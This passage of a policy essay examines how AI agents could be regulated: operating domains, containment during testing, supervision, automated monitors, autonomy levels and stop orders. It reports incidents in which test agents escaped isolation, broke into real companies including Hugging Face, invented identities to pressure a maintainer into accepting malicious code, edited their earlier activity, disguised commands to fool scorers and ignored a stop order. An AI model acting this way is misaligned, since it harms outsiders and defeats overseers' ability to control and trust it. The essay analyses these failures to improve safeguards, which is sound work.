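The checks didn't make the agents less useful either. With GPT-5, the airline agent's success rate went from 68% to 70%, which could be chance, and the car assistant's rose from 59% to 72%.

These results show that limiting an agent to a domain makes good rules possible, but not that it leads to them, since 20 of the 25 tests with a defined domain also lacked such rules. Test designers may have written no rules for general-purpose agents because they weren't trying to. The success rates cover only tasks inside each domain, so they leave out the main drawback of the limit, which is all the work the agent may no longer do.

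A stated domain can also satisfy a form while limiting almost nothing, as "everyday office tasks" would. An agent described as a purchasing assistant can still wipe a disk if it has a command line and the right password. In the example above, the other rows of the sheet provide most of the firm's protection.

The opposing view is that restricting a general-purpose agent to a list of uses defeats its purpose, and that limits on its actions and resources can replace the list. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out that without a developer who knows the task, a user who may know nothing about security must set the rules.

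Parkinson and colleagues propose a detailed way to manage without the list. The agent starts with a small baseline of access and can request more, up to an outer limit set by its owner. Extra access expires, and it draws on a budget that refills over time. Access to change things might use three times as much of the budget as access to read them, and administrative access nine times as much. The agent can see these rates when it plans, so it can choose a route that uses less of the budget or give up access it no longer needs. Nobody has yet shown how well this works in practice. Parkinson and colleagues recognise that an agent has no natural reason to save its budget, so separate software enforces it.

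Resource limits work well when they measure the harm itself. A cap of €2,000 a day holds whether the agent is buying toner or train tickets. Resource limits work poorly when the harm depends on what an action means, as in the earlier case of the refund and the theft. An email that reveals a customer's illness uses no more resources than a birthday greeting. They also don't remove the need to consider the agent's domain. Somebody has to set the outer limit, and the only sensible way to decide whether an agent should have access to the payroll is to ask what it will use that access for.

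Owners who set these limits will also mostly write them to protect themselves. A spending cap, for example, doesn't protect a stranger from unwanted emails. A regulator would have to add limits that a firm has little reason to set for itself. These could cover messages to people who have never dealt with the firm, or the number of requests the agent may send to one website in a minute, both of which are easy to count.

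Neither position holds for every agent, so the rules should depend on how much harm an agent could do within its resource limits. If it can only read public pages, make reversible changes to its user's own files, spend small sums and contact few strangers, a regulator could approve it without a list of uses, much as the EU lets low-risk drones fly without prior authorisation. An agent that can do more would need a stated job and a sheet like the one above.

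One model could do several jobs, each under separate limits. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) describes how a designed domain turns a general-purpose model into a "Job Performer". The agent would have to stop and ask whenever a task crossed from one job to another, which would be less convenient for users. The handover would also need its own checks, since permissions that are harmless in each job can be dangerous in combination.

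## Containment: testing agents before release

Someone has to test whether an agent keeps to its operating limits before customers rely on them, and an agent that breaks those limits during the test can harm outsiders. Between 20 and 28 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each discovered that agents in its tests had acted against real people or companies. All three were testing hacking skills, so the agents' task was to attack something, and all three had switched off some of the safeguards in customers' versions. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary office assistant would misbehave, but they are much more informative about how containment fails.

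### Four places to test

The simplest way to find out what a purchasing agent does when a supplier refuses its order is to run it in a simulation, with an invented supplier and website. The developer can repeat the test thousands of times and plant temptations, such as a manager's account with no password. Nobody outside is at risk as long as the simulation has no route to the internet. But the simulation contains only what its builders thought of, and the agent may notice that the supplier is fake and behave differently.

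Even an elaborate simulation leaves out a lot. AISI's hardest simulation, Zero Energy, imitates the well-defended network of a research company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run. But the network was small and had no real users and no security staff to respond to an intruder, so the result does not show that the models could break into a well-staffed company. A set-up error also started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, which made the scores harder to interpret. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI had turned the internet off, so the error harmed nobody.

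The developer could instead install the supplier's real ordering software on an isolated server. This copy has the faults and quirks of real software, which a simulation usually lacks. Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several laboratories, runs one set of tests on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws, some of them in widely used software. A copy doesn't show how people would react, because nobody works there. Testing on it can also put outsiders at risk, since a flaw in the copy probably exists wherever the same software runs. The tester has to report the flaw to the software's maker and keep the test records secret until there is a fix. Some services can't be copied because only their owners have the software.

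With authorised targets, the supplier agrees to let the agent place test orders on its live system. The two companies can agree on the hours, rule out certain actions and have staff ready to cancel orders. In a milder version, UK Government teams ran advanced models on the government's own published code. On a live system, the developer can see how the agent deals with real staff and data, although staff who know about the test may be more alert than usual. The supplier's consent doesn't cover its customers, whose orders the agent might disrupt. It doesn't cover other companies either, so the agent still needs a barrier that keeps it on the authorised system.

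A live-internet test lets the agent approach any supplier. It is the only one of these tests that shows how the agent treats strangers who don't know they are part of a test, but it also exposes everyone the agent can reach to risk. The results are hard to reproduce because websites change between runs. The tester also sees only the agent's side of each exchange, so the records may show that the agent sent an email but not how much trouble the email caused.

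### Access granted on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge, with seven models and two simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the live internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

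In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs, took 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, out of 35. That implies that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%.

These rates are hard to interpret because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, which later agents did. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. Open internet access therefore exposed outsiders to risk and made the runs less independent than AISI's measurements required.

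In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. In another instance, a member of the public suspected that some code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. In both cases, containment in effect relied on outsiders who did not know that there was a test. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

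AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour. An error in some prompts implied that the task had no solution within its scope, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named some systems as off limits, according to OpenAI, but it did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI had thought such instructions might be unnecessary for models trained to behave well. It had also judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not revisit that judgement soon enough.

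The agents also had much broader access than they needed. Downloading tools does not require opening accounts, posting comments or sending files to strangers. A proxy that allowed only downloads from a short list of sites would have prevented most of this, though it would also have limited the agents to tools that AISI had anticipated.

### Access left open by mistake

After OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July, Anthropic checked 141,006 past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Irregular had supplied the test environment, and because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, machines that should have been offline were connected to the internet. Anthropic had stated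 in its prompt that there was no internet access.

In four runs, an older model, Opus 4.7, was looking for an invented company whose name matched a real website's address. It attacked the real company instead and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued.

In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that this must be a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026.

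An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own after determining that the company was real and unconnected to the exercise.

Anthropic sees a possible sign that newer models respond better, but notes that the comparison was not controlled. The wording of the prompt may matter as much as the model. A prompt that describes everything as a simulation gives the agent a reason to treat every target as permitted, which is harmless only while the environment is sealed. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the permitted systems. Such a list would also have remained correct after the isolation failed.

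Other laboratories also used Irregular's environment. In a test of an OpenAI model, the name of an invented target again matched a real website's address, and the model broke into that site, according to OpenAI. Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents with other laboratories, which OpenAI does not name. Meta and Google reportedly also had incidents in tests that Irregular ran. When several developers rely on one contractor, a single mistake can expose outsiders to all of their agents.

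### A barrier that failed

OpenAI's agents got past their isolation while the company was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they could reach one internal service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. They found previously unknown flaws in that service, then used it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

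Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated what happened next. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They entered dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

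Impossible tasks caused much of the trouble. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that were stuck looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to beat.

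The agents also influenced one another. One paused because its instructions did not cover hacking a real company, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to join the attack, but Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 active on the message board during its main phase took part.

OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the package service. The security team rebuilt it and the tests resumed, but those in charge of the repair did not know about the agents' message board, which agents had re-created by 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI made the connection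 four days later.

The outside investigators worked at OpenAI for six days without payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. Their investigation did not cover the missed warnings, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned remedies, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of these.

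OpenAI has software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had already improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Ordinary safeguards also make a large difference. In a later test, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure when they ran with the harness and instructions that ChatGPT uses.

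### Recreating the attack without real targets

In September 2026 AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would behave as Mythos 5 had in July. This time the open-source projects, their maintainers and the internet were simulated. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. With its cyber classifiers off, it completed an attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

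A simulation also let AISI change one condition and rerun the test. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally attacked the simulated internet. The model often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Such an experiment would be hard to repeat on real maintainers, because they would soon become suspicious.

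The figures depend on both willingness and skill, since a failed attack does not count as a completed one. Part of the rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra may therefore reflect greater ability. OpenAI's own safety report on GPT-6 Astra concludes that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both results could be right, because that report relies partly on a simulation of internal coding work, in which an agent has less reason to attack anyone. Developers should not assume that good behaviour in one kind of work carries over to another.

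AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its result. If GPT-6 Astra recognised that the maintainers were fake, it may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet, or it may have behaved better than usual because it recognised a test. AISI says only that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The test also started from a failure that AISI already knew about, and AISI acknowledges that how to find failures no earlier model has shown is still an open question.

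### What the testers changed

AISI now requires testers to justify internet access for hacking tests instead of allowing it by default. It is adding the detailed network controls that it already had in its other evaluations. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. AISI's 1 October update describes the security changes it has made so far and the work that remains.

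Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It plans to monitor test records continuously and to check its contractors more rigorously. Irregular paused the affected tests and added safeguards, and it is writing guidance on containment.

OpenAI's changes go further, in line with the seriousness of its failure. It has paused some of its training and built network controls meant to stop one compromised machine or service from opening a way to the internet by itself. Its reasoning monitor must now run on all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. It said it would review how it agrees on the scope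 of tests by outside bodies and how it handles requests for internet access or reduced safeguards in those tests.

Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. AISI's new rule addresses access that testers grant too readily, but it would not have helped Anthropic, which believed the internet was off. Anthropic could have discovered its mistake with a simple check. Before each run, a program on the test machine tries to contact an outside server that the tester controls, and the run does not start if the server answers. That check would not have caught OpenAI's problem, because the ordinary route was closed when the tests began. OpenAI needed a second barrier that did not depend on the first.

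OpenAI's new network controls follow the same principle as medium containment for drones. So far, the evidence for them is mainly OpenAI's own statement, and European drone regulators give little weight to that kind of evidence from an operator.

Monitoring also depends on reliable records. In about 7% of the OpenAI test records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had disguised commands it was running. The falsifications were small and seemed meant to fool the scorer, not human investigators. Still, a tester should record network traffic on a separate machine that the agent can't reach.

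### May a test expose people who have not agreed to it?

The case for realistic tests is that they could prevent wider harm after release. A released agent can reach far more people than any test, and attackers will use it with full internet access. A few outsiders might reasonably bear a small risk if the test reveals a danger to everyone else. Simulations can't fully replace such tests, because agents may recognise a simulation and its builders can't include failures nobody has imagined. AISI's September simulation was useful partly because the July incident had shown what to look for.

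This is a good argument for some live-internet tests, but it doesn't justify the one AISI ran. AISI gave agents internet access so that they could fetch tools, not to learn how they treat strangers, and it had no monitoring designed for that. AISI later learned something from the maintainer's accidental exposure, but a tester can't justify taking a risk with a discovery it didn't expect.

Critics of such tests point out that the people exposed had no say, got nothing in return, and had to deal with the consequences before they knew the cause. Hugging Face had to contain the attack and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its chief executive later said he believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but Hugging Face had not agreed to the test. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's incidents could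 not have complained earlier, because they had not noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them.

Like the maintainer in AISI's test, pedestrians don't consent to road tests, but in California a regulator decides on their behalf, local officials get notice of driverless tests, and the company must be able to pay damages. The maintainer had none of these protections. AISI also removed the cyber classifiers and allowed internet access at the same time, whereas a car in a road test keeps its working brakes. Anthropic states that testing without the usual safeguards is safe only in a properly contained environment.

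A sensible rule would forbid testers to expose strangers to an agent whose safeguards have been removed. Testers could measure a model's full hacking ability in a simulation or a sealed copy of a real site, and observe how it behaves among strangers only with every safeguard on and strict limits on what it may post or send. The main objection is that criminals may find ways to remove the safeguards, so somebody needs to know how an agent without them treats real people. Paid volunteers could help by maintaining projects on a sealed copy of a code-sharing site, knowing that some of their contributors might be deceptive agents but not which ones. This would be slower and more expensive than using the internet, and the volunteers might be more suspicious than real maintainers, but they would have agreed to take part.

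The owner of a platform can't give this consent for its users. GitHub, where AISI's agent approached the maintainer, could allow a test on its own servers, but the maintainer would still not have consented. Research ethics offers a better model for the live tests that remain. American rules on research with human subjects let an ethics board waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study would not be practicable without the waiver. A test of an agent that reads public web pages at a human pace could probably meet both conditions. A test in which the agent might deceive a maintainer into accepting malicious code would not meet the first, and the September simulation suggests that it would often not meet the second.

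The board should also be independent of the tester. AISI is a government body, but it was running the test in July, so its own approval could not replace the maintainer's consent.

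## Supervision: who watches an agent and can stop it

Once a live test or a release begins, someone has to notice when the agent goes wrong and be able to intervene. Supervision ranges from a person approving every action before the agent takes it to a person reading the records afterwards. Looser supervision takes less work, but it gives the agent more time to do harm before anyone reacts.

### Approving actions

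If a human buyer approved every action of the purchasing agent described earlier, she would see each order, change and cancellation before it took effect. She could catch any mistake visible in a single action, such as an order for 30 boxes instead of 30 cartridges. She would probably miss an order split across several days, because each part would look normal. If the agent took 60 actions an hour and she spent ten seconds reviewing each, supervising that one agent would take up a sixth of her time.

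The larger problem is that people stop reading the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so that rate alone is little evidence that people aren't reading them. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

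The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing permission requests with an automated check. But people three times as vigilant as the testers would still have missed most of the dangerous commands. Many real users avoid the requests, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them switched off.

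If an agent asks for approval only of risky actions, people should have more attention for each request. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, although plans also give them more to disagree with. It is hard to decide in advance which actions are risky. A rule can easily cover payments above €500, but the risk of other actions depends on context. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a program) from a shared server. Deleting a branch on the user's own machine would often have been harmless.

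Users also approve actions with their own interests in mind. They have good reason to stop a payment to the wrong person, but less reason to stop an email that bothers only a stranger.

### Watching live

A supervisor who watches an agent live can catch problems that nobody thought to put on a list of risky actions. This works only if the supervisor pays attention. The best-documented case of a supervisor failing to do so is the 2018 crash of a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in 2019.

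According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's test car detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a collision, and relied on the test driver to act. It had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

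The test driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and prevent the crash.

The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but also called it a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. Research in aviation and industrial control has found the same tendency. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so improving an automated system can make its supervisor less reliable.

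Uber's management had weakened the supervision further. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of people in each car from two to one, who also had to log unusual events on a tablet. A camera recorded the drivers, but their supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule on phone use in the few checks they made over ten months. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a system that sends an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

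People who supervise coding agents also change their habits with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The share of turns that users interrupt also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets these changes as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. However, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* observes that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

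Users' reasons for interrupting also weaken Anthropic's interpretation, because they show that users were present but not that users were watching for harm. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action is not among the five common reasons Anthropic lists, though some of the corrections may have stopped one.

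Agents also stop on their own to ask questions, and on complex tasks Claude Code does this more often than its users interrupt it. These pauses help only if a person answers. In AISI's September simulation, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automatic reply as permission.

### Automated monitors

An automated monitor can check every action without getting tired. Claude Code's monitor is an AI model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks actions that the user does not seem to have authorised. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to go back to asking the user for approval.

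In the study with paid testers, Anthropic's monitor blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed. Requiring approval from both the monitor and the tester would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

The monitor is less reliable when an agent oversteps while trying to be helpful. Anthropic collected 52 real cases of this, and an earlier version of the monitor missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says the monitor does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

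False alarms matter too, even at a low rate. The same version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Suppose a company's agents take 60,000 actions in an hour, six of them dangerous. At these rates, the monitor would catch about five of the six and raise about 240 false alarms. Since 98% of the alerts would be false, a person who received them all might soon dismiss them as readily as users approve requests. Letting the agent try again avoids most of these alerts, but then a person may not hear about a dangerous attempt unless the agent repeats it.

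### Reviewing the records

Reviewing an agent's records afterwards is too late to prevent the first harm, but it can reveal patterns that nobody would see in a single action. Anthropic discovered the break-ins by its models only when it searched old test runs, months after the first break-in.

Reviewers who read a sample of sessions are more likely to find common faults than rare ones. If they read a random 5% of sessions, a fault that occurs in 20 sessions has a 64% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, while a fault that occurs in one session has a 5% chance. Records are also useless if nobody looks at them, as Uber's unwatched recordings show.

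### Levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents into five levels by the role each leaves to its user. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent helps when asked, for example by summarising a report. At level 2, the user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it. At level 3, the agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can pause it or request changes but may have no way to take over. At level 4, the agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for an important step. At level 5, it delivers a finished report, and the user can only read its activity log or switch it off.

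The roles correspond loosely to those of the people who supervise driverless cars:

| Level | User's role | Nearest role for a car | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Remote driver | A remote driver may have no automated help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Test driver | A test driver has to watch all the time |
| 3 | Consultant | Remote assistant | An assistant helps with particular situations, not the whole task |
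| 4 | Approver | Germany's technical supervisor | The supervisor can also switch the car off at any time |
| 5 | Observer | Remote monitor | A remote monitor can often call in a colleague who can do more |

Remote assistance may suit agents better than it suits cars. Hans and Walter (2025) point out in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* that a car has to stop before a remote assistant can guide it through a problem, which can hold up traffic, while a remote driver can take over on the move. Hans works for a company that provides remote driving, but the point is sound. An agent can usually wait for an answer without causing harm, unless it is halfway through a task like replacing an order.

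A person's help can also take a system into conditions it cannot handle alone. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, consider a car that a remote operator is guiding through roadworks outside its operational design domain. If the connection fails, the car may not be able to stop safely by itself. They would allow remote operation only where the car can still reach a minimal risk condition without the operator. Similarly, a supervisor should be able to approve work outside an agent's operating limits only if the agent has a safe fallback for when the supervisor stops responding.

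Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design choice separate from its capabilities. This is useful to regulators, who could order a company to lower an agent's level after an incident, much as California can now put a test driver back in a car. But the level does not measure risk. An agent that can only use a calculator might run at level 5 without harming anyone. Feng and colleagues also note that a level 4 agent that can do something dangerous after one careless click is about as risky as a level 5 agent that does it alone.

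*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets an agent's permissions separately from its autonomy. At one level of its scale, every consequential action needs human approval or an equivalent outside confirmation. At another, the agent acts alone within set bounds, and at a higher level it may also delegate to other agents. Feng and colleagues have no separate level for delegation. Their "user" can be an AI agent, so even a low level does not guarantee that a human is involved.

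Scales also use the same words differently, as the comparison in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) shows. At level 2 of one scale, the AI is a consultant to the human, while at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the human is a consultant to the AI. A rule that permits agents "up to level 3" would therefore have to name the scale or, preferably, describe what the human must be able to do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that firms build for themselves, has adopted Feng and colleagues' scale.

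### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with an *autonomy case*, which resembles a safety case but argues only that the agent stays at or below a stated level. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. A new model, tool or working environment could invalidate the certificate, so the developer would have to renew it, with a faster procedure for minor changes. The scheme would cover new software, which California's list of changes for cars leaves out.

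In the proposed test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it doesn't, a person gives it approvals, then advice, and then more help in each further round until it succeeds. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

This test measures how much help an agent needs to complete its tasks, but a regulator would also want to know whether the agent asks before doing something harmful. An agent might finish every task alone by taking risks it should have checked with someone. The test would correctly place it at level 5 but would not measure those risks. A better test would include tasks in which the right choice is to stop and ask, and would count carrying on as a failure.

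### How many supervisors a fleet needs

California's rules for cars contain no staffing ratio that a regulator could copy. For agents that escalate problems to people, the basic calculation is:

supervisors kept busy = agents × escalations per agent per hour × minutes per escalation ÷ 60

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 agents, each agent escalates a problem to a person once every two hours, and each problem takes three minutes to handle. Handling these problems would keep 1,000 × 0.5 × 3 ÷ 60 = 25 people busy. If each agent takes 60 actions an hour and each approval takes ten seconds, approving every action would keep 167 people busy.

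Exactly 25 supervisors would not be enough, because they could never catch up after a busy spell. By a standard call-centre formula, 30 supervisors would answer about 89% of escalations within 30 seconds, California's limit for emergency calls.

The formula assumes the agents run into trouble independently. If a widely used website changes its login page, 400 agents might escalate in the same minute. Thirty supervisors can handle 600 problems an hour, but ordinary problems use up to 500 of those. Even if the waiting agents raise nothing new, clearing the queue would take about two hours and ten minutes. Handling all 400 within six minutes would require 200 people for these cases alone. Waymo had a similar problem during the San Francisco blackout.

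More reliable agents can make such a surge harder to handle. If each agent escalated only once every 20 hours, five supervisors would give about the same service on an ordinary day. But they would need nearly seven hours to clear the same queue of 400 escalations. They would also have had less practice, and probably less reason to stay alert.

When all the escalations have one cause, a supervisor could make a single decision for all 400 agents, but a mistake would then affect all of them. A company could also pause part of its fleet automatically when the queue gets too long, if the agents can wait safely. A regulator could require the company to show how it would cope if a stated share of its agents escalated at once.

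### What a regulator could require

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require human approval of every action, because this would slow users down without necessarily making agents safer. It wants them to ask instead whether people are in a position to monitor effectively and intervene. The company sells agents and would benefit from that approach, but its study of paid testers supports the argument against requiring approval of every action. The proposed alternative is too weak a standard unless someone measures how effective the monitoring is. Uber's test driver was in a position to intervene, sitting behind the wheel with the brake pedal in reach, but did not brake in time to prevent the crash.

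A regulator could instead require evidence that supervisors notice problems. A company could occasionally insert a harmless imitation of a dangerous request among the requests supervisors review, and record how many supervisors refuse it. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. If too few supervisors refused, the company would have to send them fewer requests, shorten their shifts or give the agent less autonomy. Mandatory approval would still make sense for actions that are hard to reverse or that affect strangers. Only about 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample from its business customers appeared irreversible, so this rule need not create many requests.

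The most basic condition for an automated monitor is that it is switched on. OpenAI's was off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A regulator could also require a company to report how many dangerous actions its monitor misses and how many false alarms it raises, with an outside body choosing some of the test cases. Anthropic has done something like this with Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, which shared one set of attacks with the company and kept another secret. Across both sets, the monitor's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. A company should also have to name who receives serious alerts, and pause the agent if nobody responds in time.

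These measurements would need to be repeated whenever the agent's model changes, especially for monitors that read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, so a monitor that worked well on an older model may miss more on this one. A regulator could require developers to publish the results with each new model and, if the monitor has become less effective, to narrow the agent's operating limits or require more human approval. It could also require a second monitor that checks only the agent's actions, as Claude Code's does, and so does not depend on readable reasoning.

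## Communication: stopping, identifying and reporting

A supervisor who notices a problem can do little about it unless an order to stop reaches the agent and takes effect. Outside the company, website operators need to know whose agent is visiting, people who get unwanted emails from an agent need someone to contact, and the authorities need to hear about serious incidents.

### Stopping an agent

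Before stopping an agent, a supervisor should know what it is doing. A condition on communication between them would therefore start by requiring status reports that list the current task, the next step and any unfinished commitments, such as an order the agent has placed but not paid for. Many products don't offer such reports. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents on 30 widely used agents and found that only ten gave users a detailed record of the agent's actions.

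Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the agents, but found none for four agents that act on their own. Some business platforms only allow users to stop every agent at once. The figures are for the end of 2025, and some agents may have undocumented stop features. Only four developers gave substantive comments on their products' entries.

A stop order also has to work when the model ignores it. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried many times to stop an agent that was deleting her email inbox. According to the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, she had to run to her desktop computer to shut it down. A model processes an order typed into a chat as more text, and may carry on regardless. The order should go to the harness, which can block further tool calls whatever the model outputs. It should also go to the services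 that issued the agent's credentials, in case the harness has failed.

### The stand-down drill

Homeland Security Newswire recommends a *stand-down drill*, which checks that an agent told to stop has lost its access to systems and is no longer acting. The agent's own report that it has stopped is not proof of either. Agents that normally work as a team should do the drill together, because one may continue work that another has dropped.

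With a supplier's agreement, the firm could run the drill while both copies of the purchasing agent described earlier are placing orders. A buyer sends the stop order without warning and notes the time. A colleague then tries each of the agent's credentials, and every system should refuse them. Those credentials last up to 60 minutes, so a stop order that only prevented their renewal could leave the agent with nearly an hour of access.

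The colleague next searches the supplier's records for anything the agent did after the order, since the agent's own log may be incomplete. The search should include scheduled jobs, helper agents and messages that another agent could pick up. Someone should repeat the search a few days later, because OpenAI's agents re-created their message board after a repair in July.

The drill measures the time from the order to stop to the agent's last action, and a regulator could set a maximum for it. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, similarly asks firms how long they would take to replace every credential, human and non-human, and when they last did it "for real rather than on paper". The order should interrupt a task, because a drill on an idle agent would be too easy to pass.

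### Stopping halfway through a task

Cutting off an agent can leave a task in a worse state than letting the agent finish, as with the purchasing agent's half-replaced order. A lost connection can also make it unclear what the agent has done. Suppose an agent is paying 200 invoices and loses its connection after sending payment 120 but before the bank confirms it. If the agent resumes at 120, it may pay that supplier twice, but if it resumes at 121, the supplier may get nothing. Payment software often solves this by giving each payment a unique reference, so that the bank ignores a repeat. An agent that fills in a web form made for people may not have this protection.

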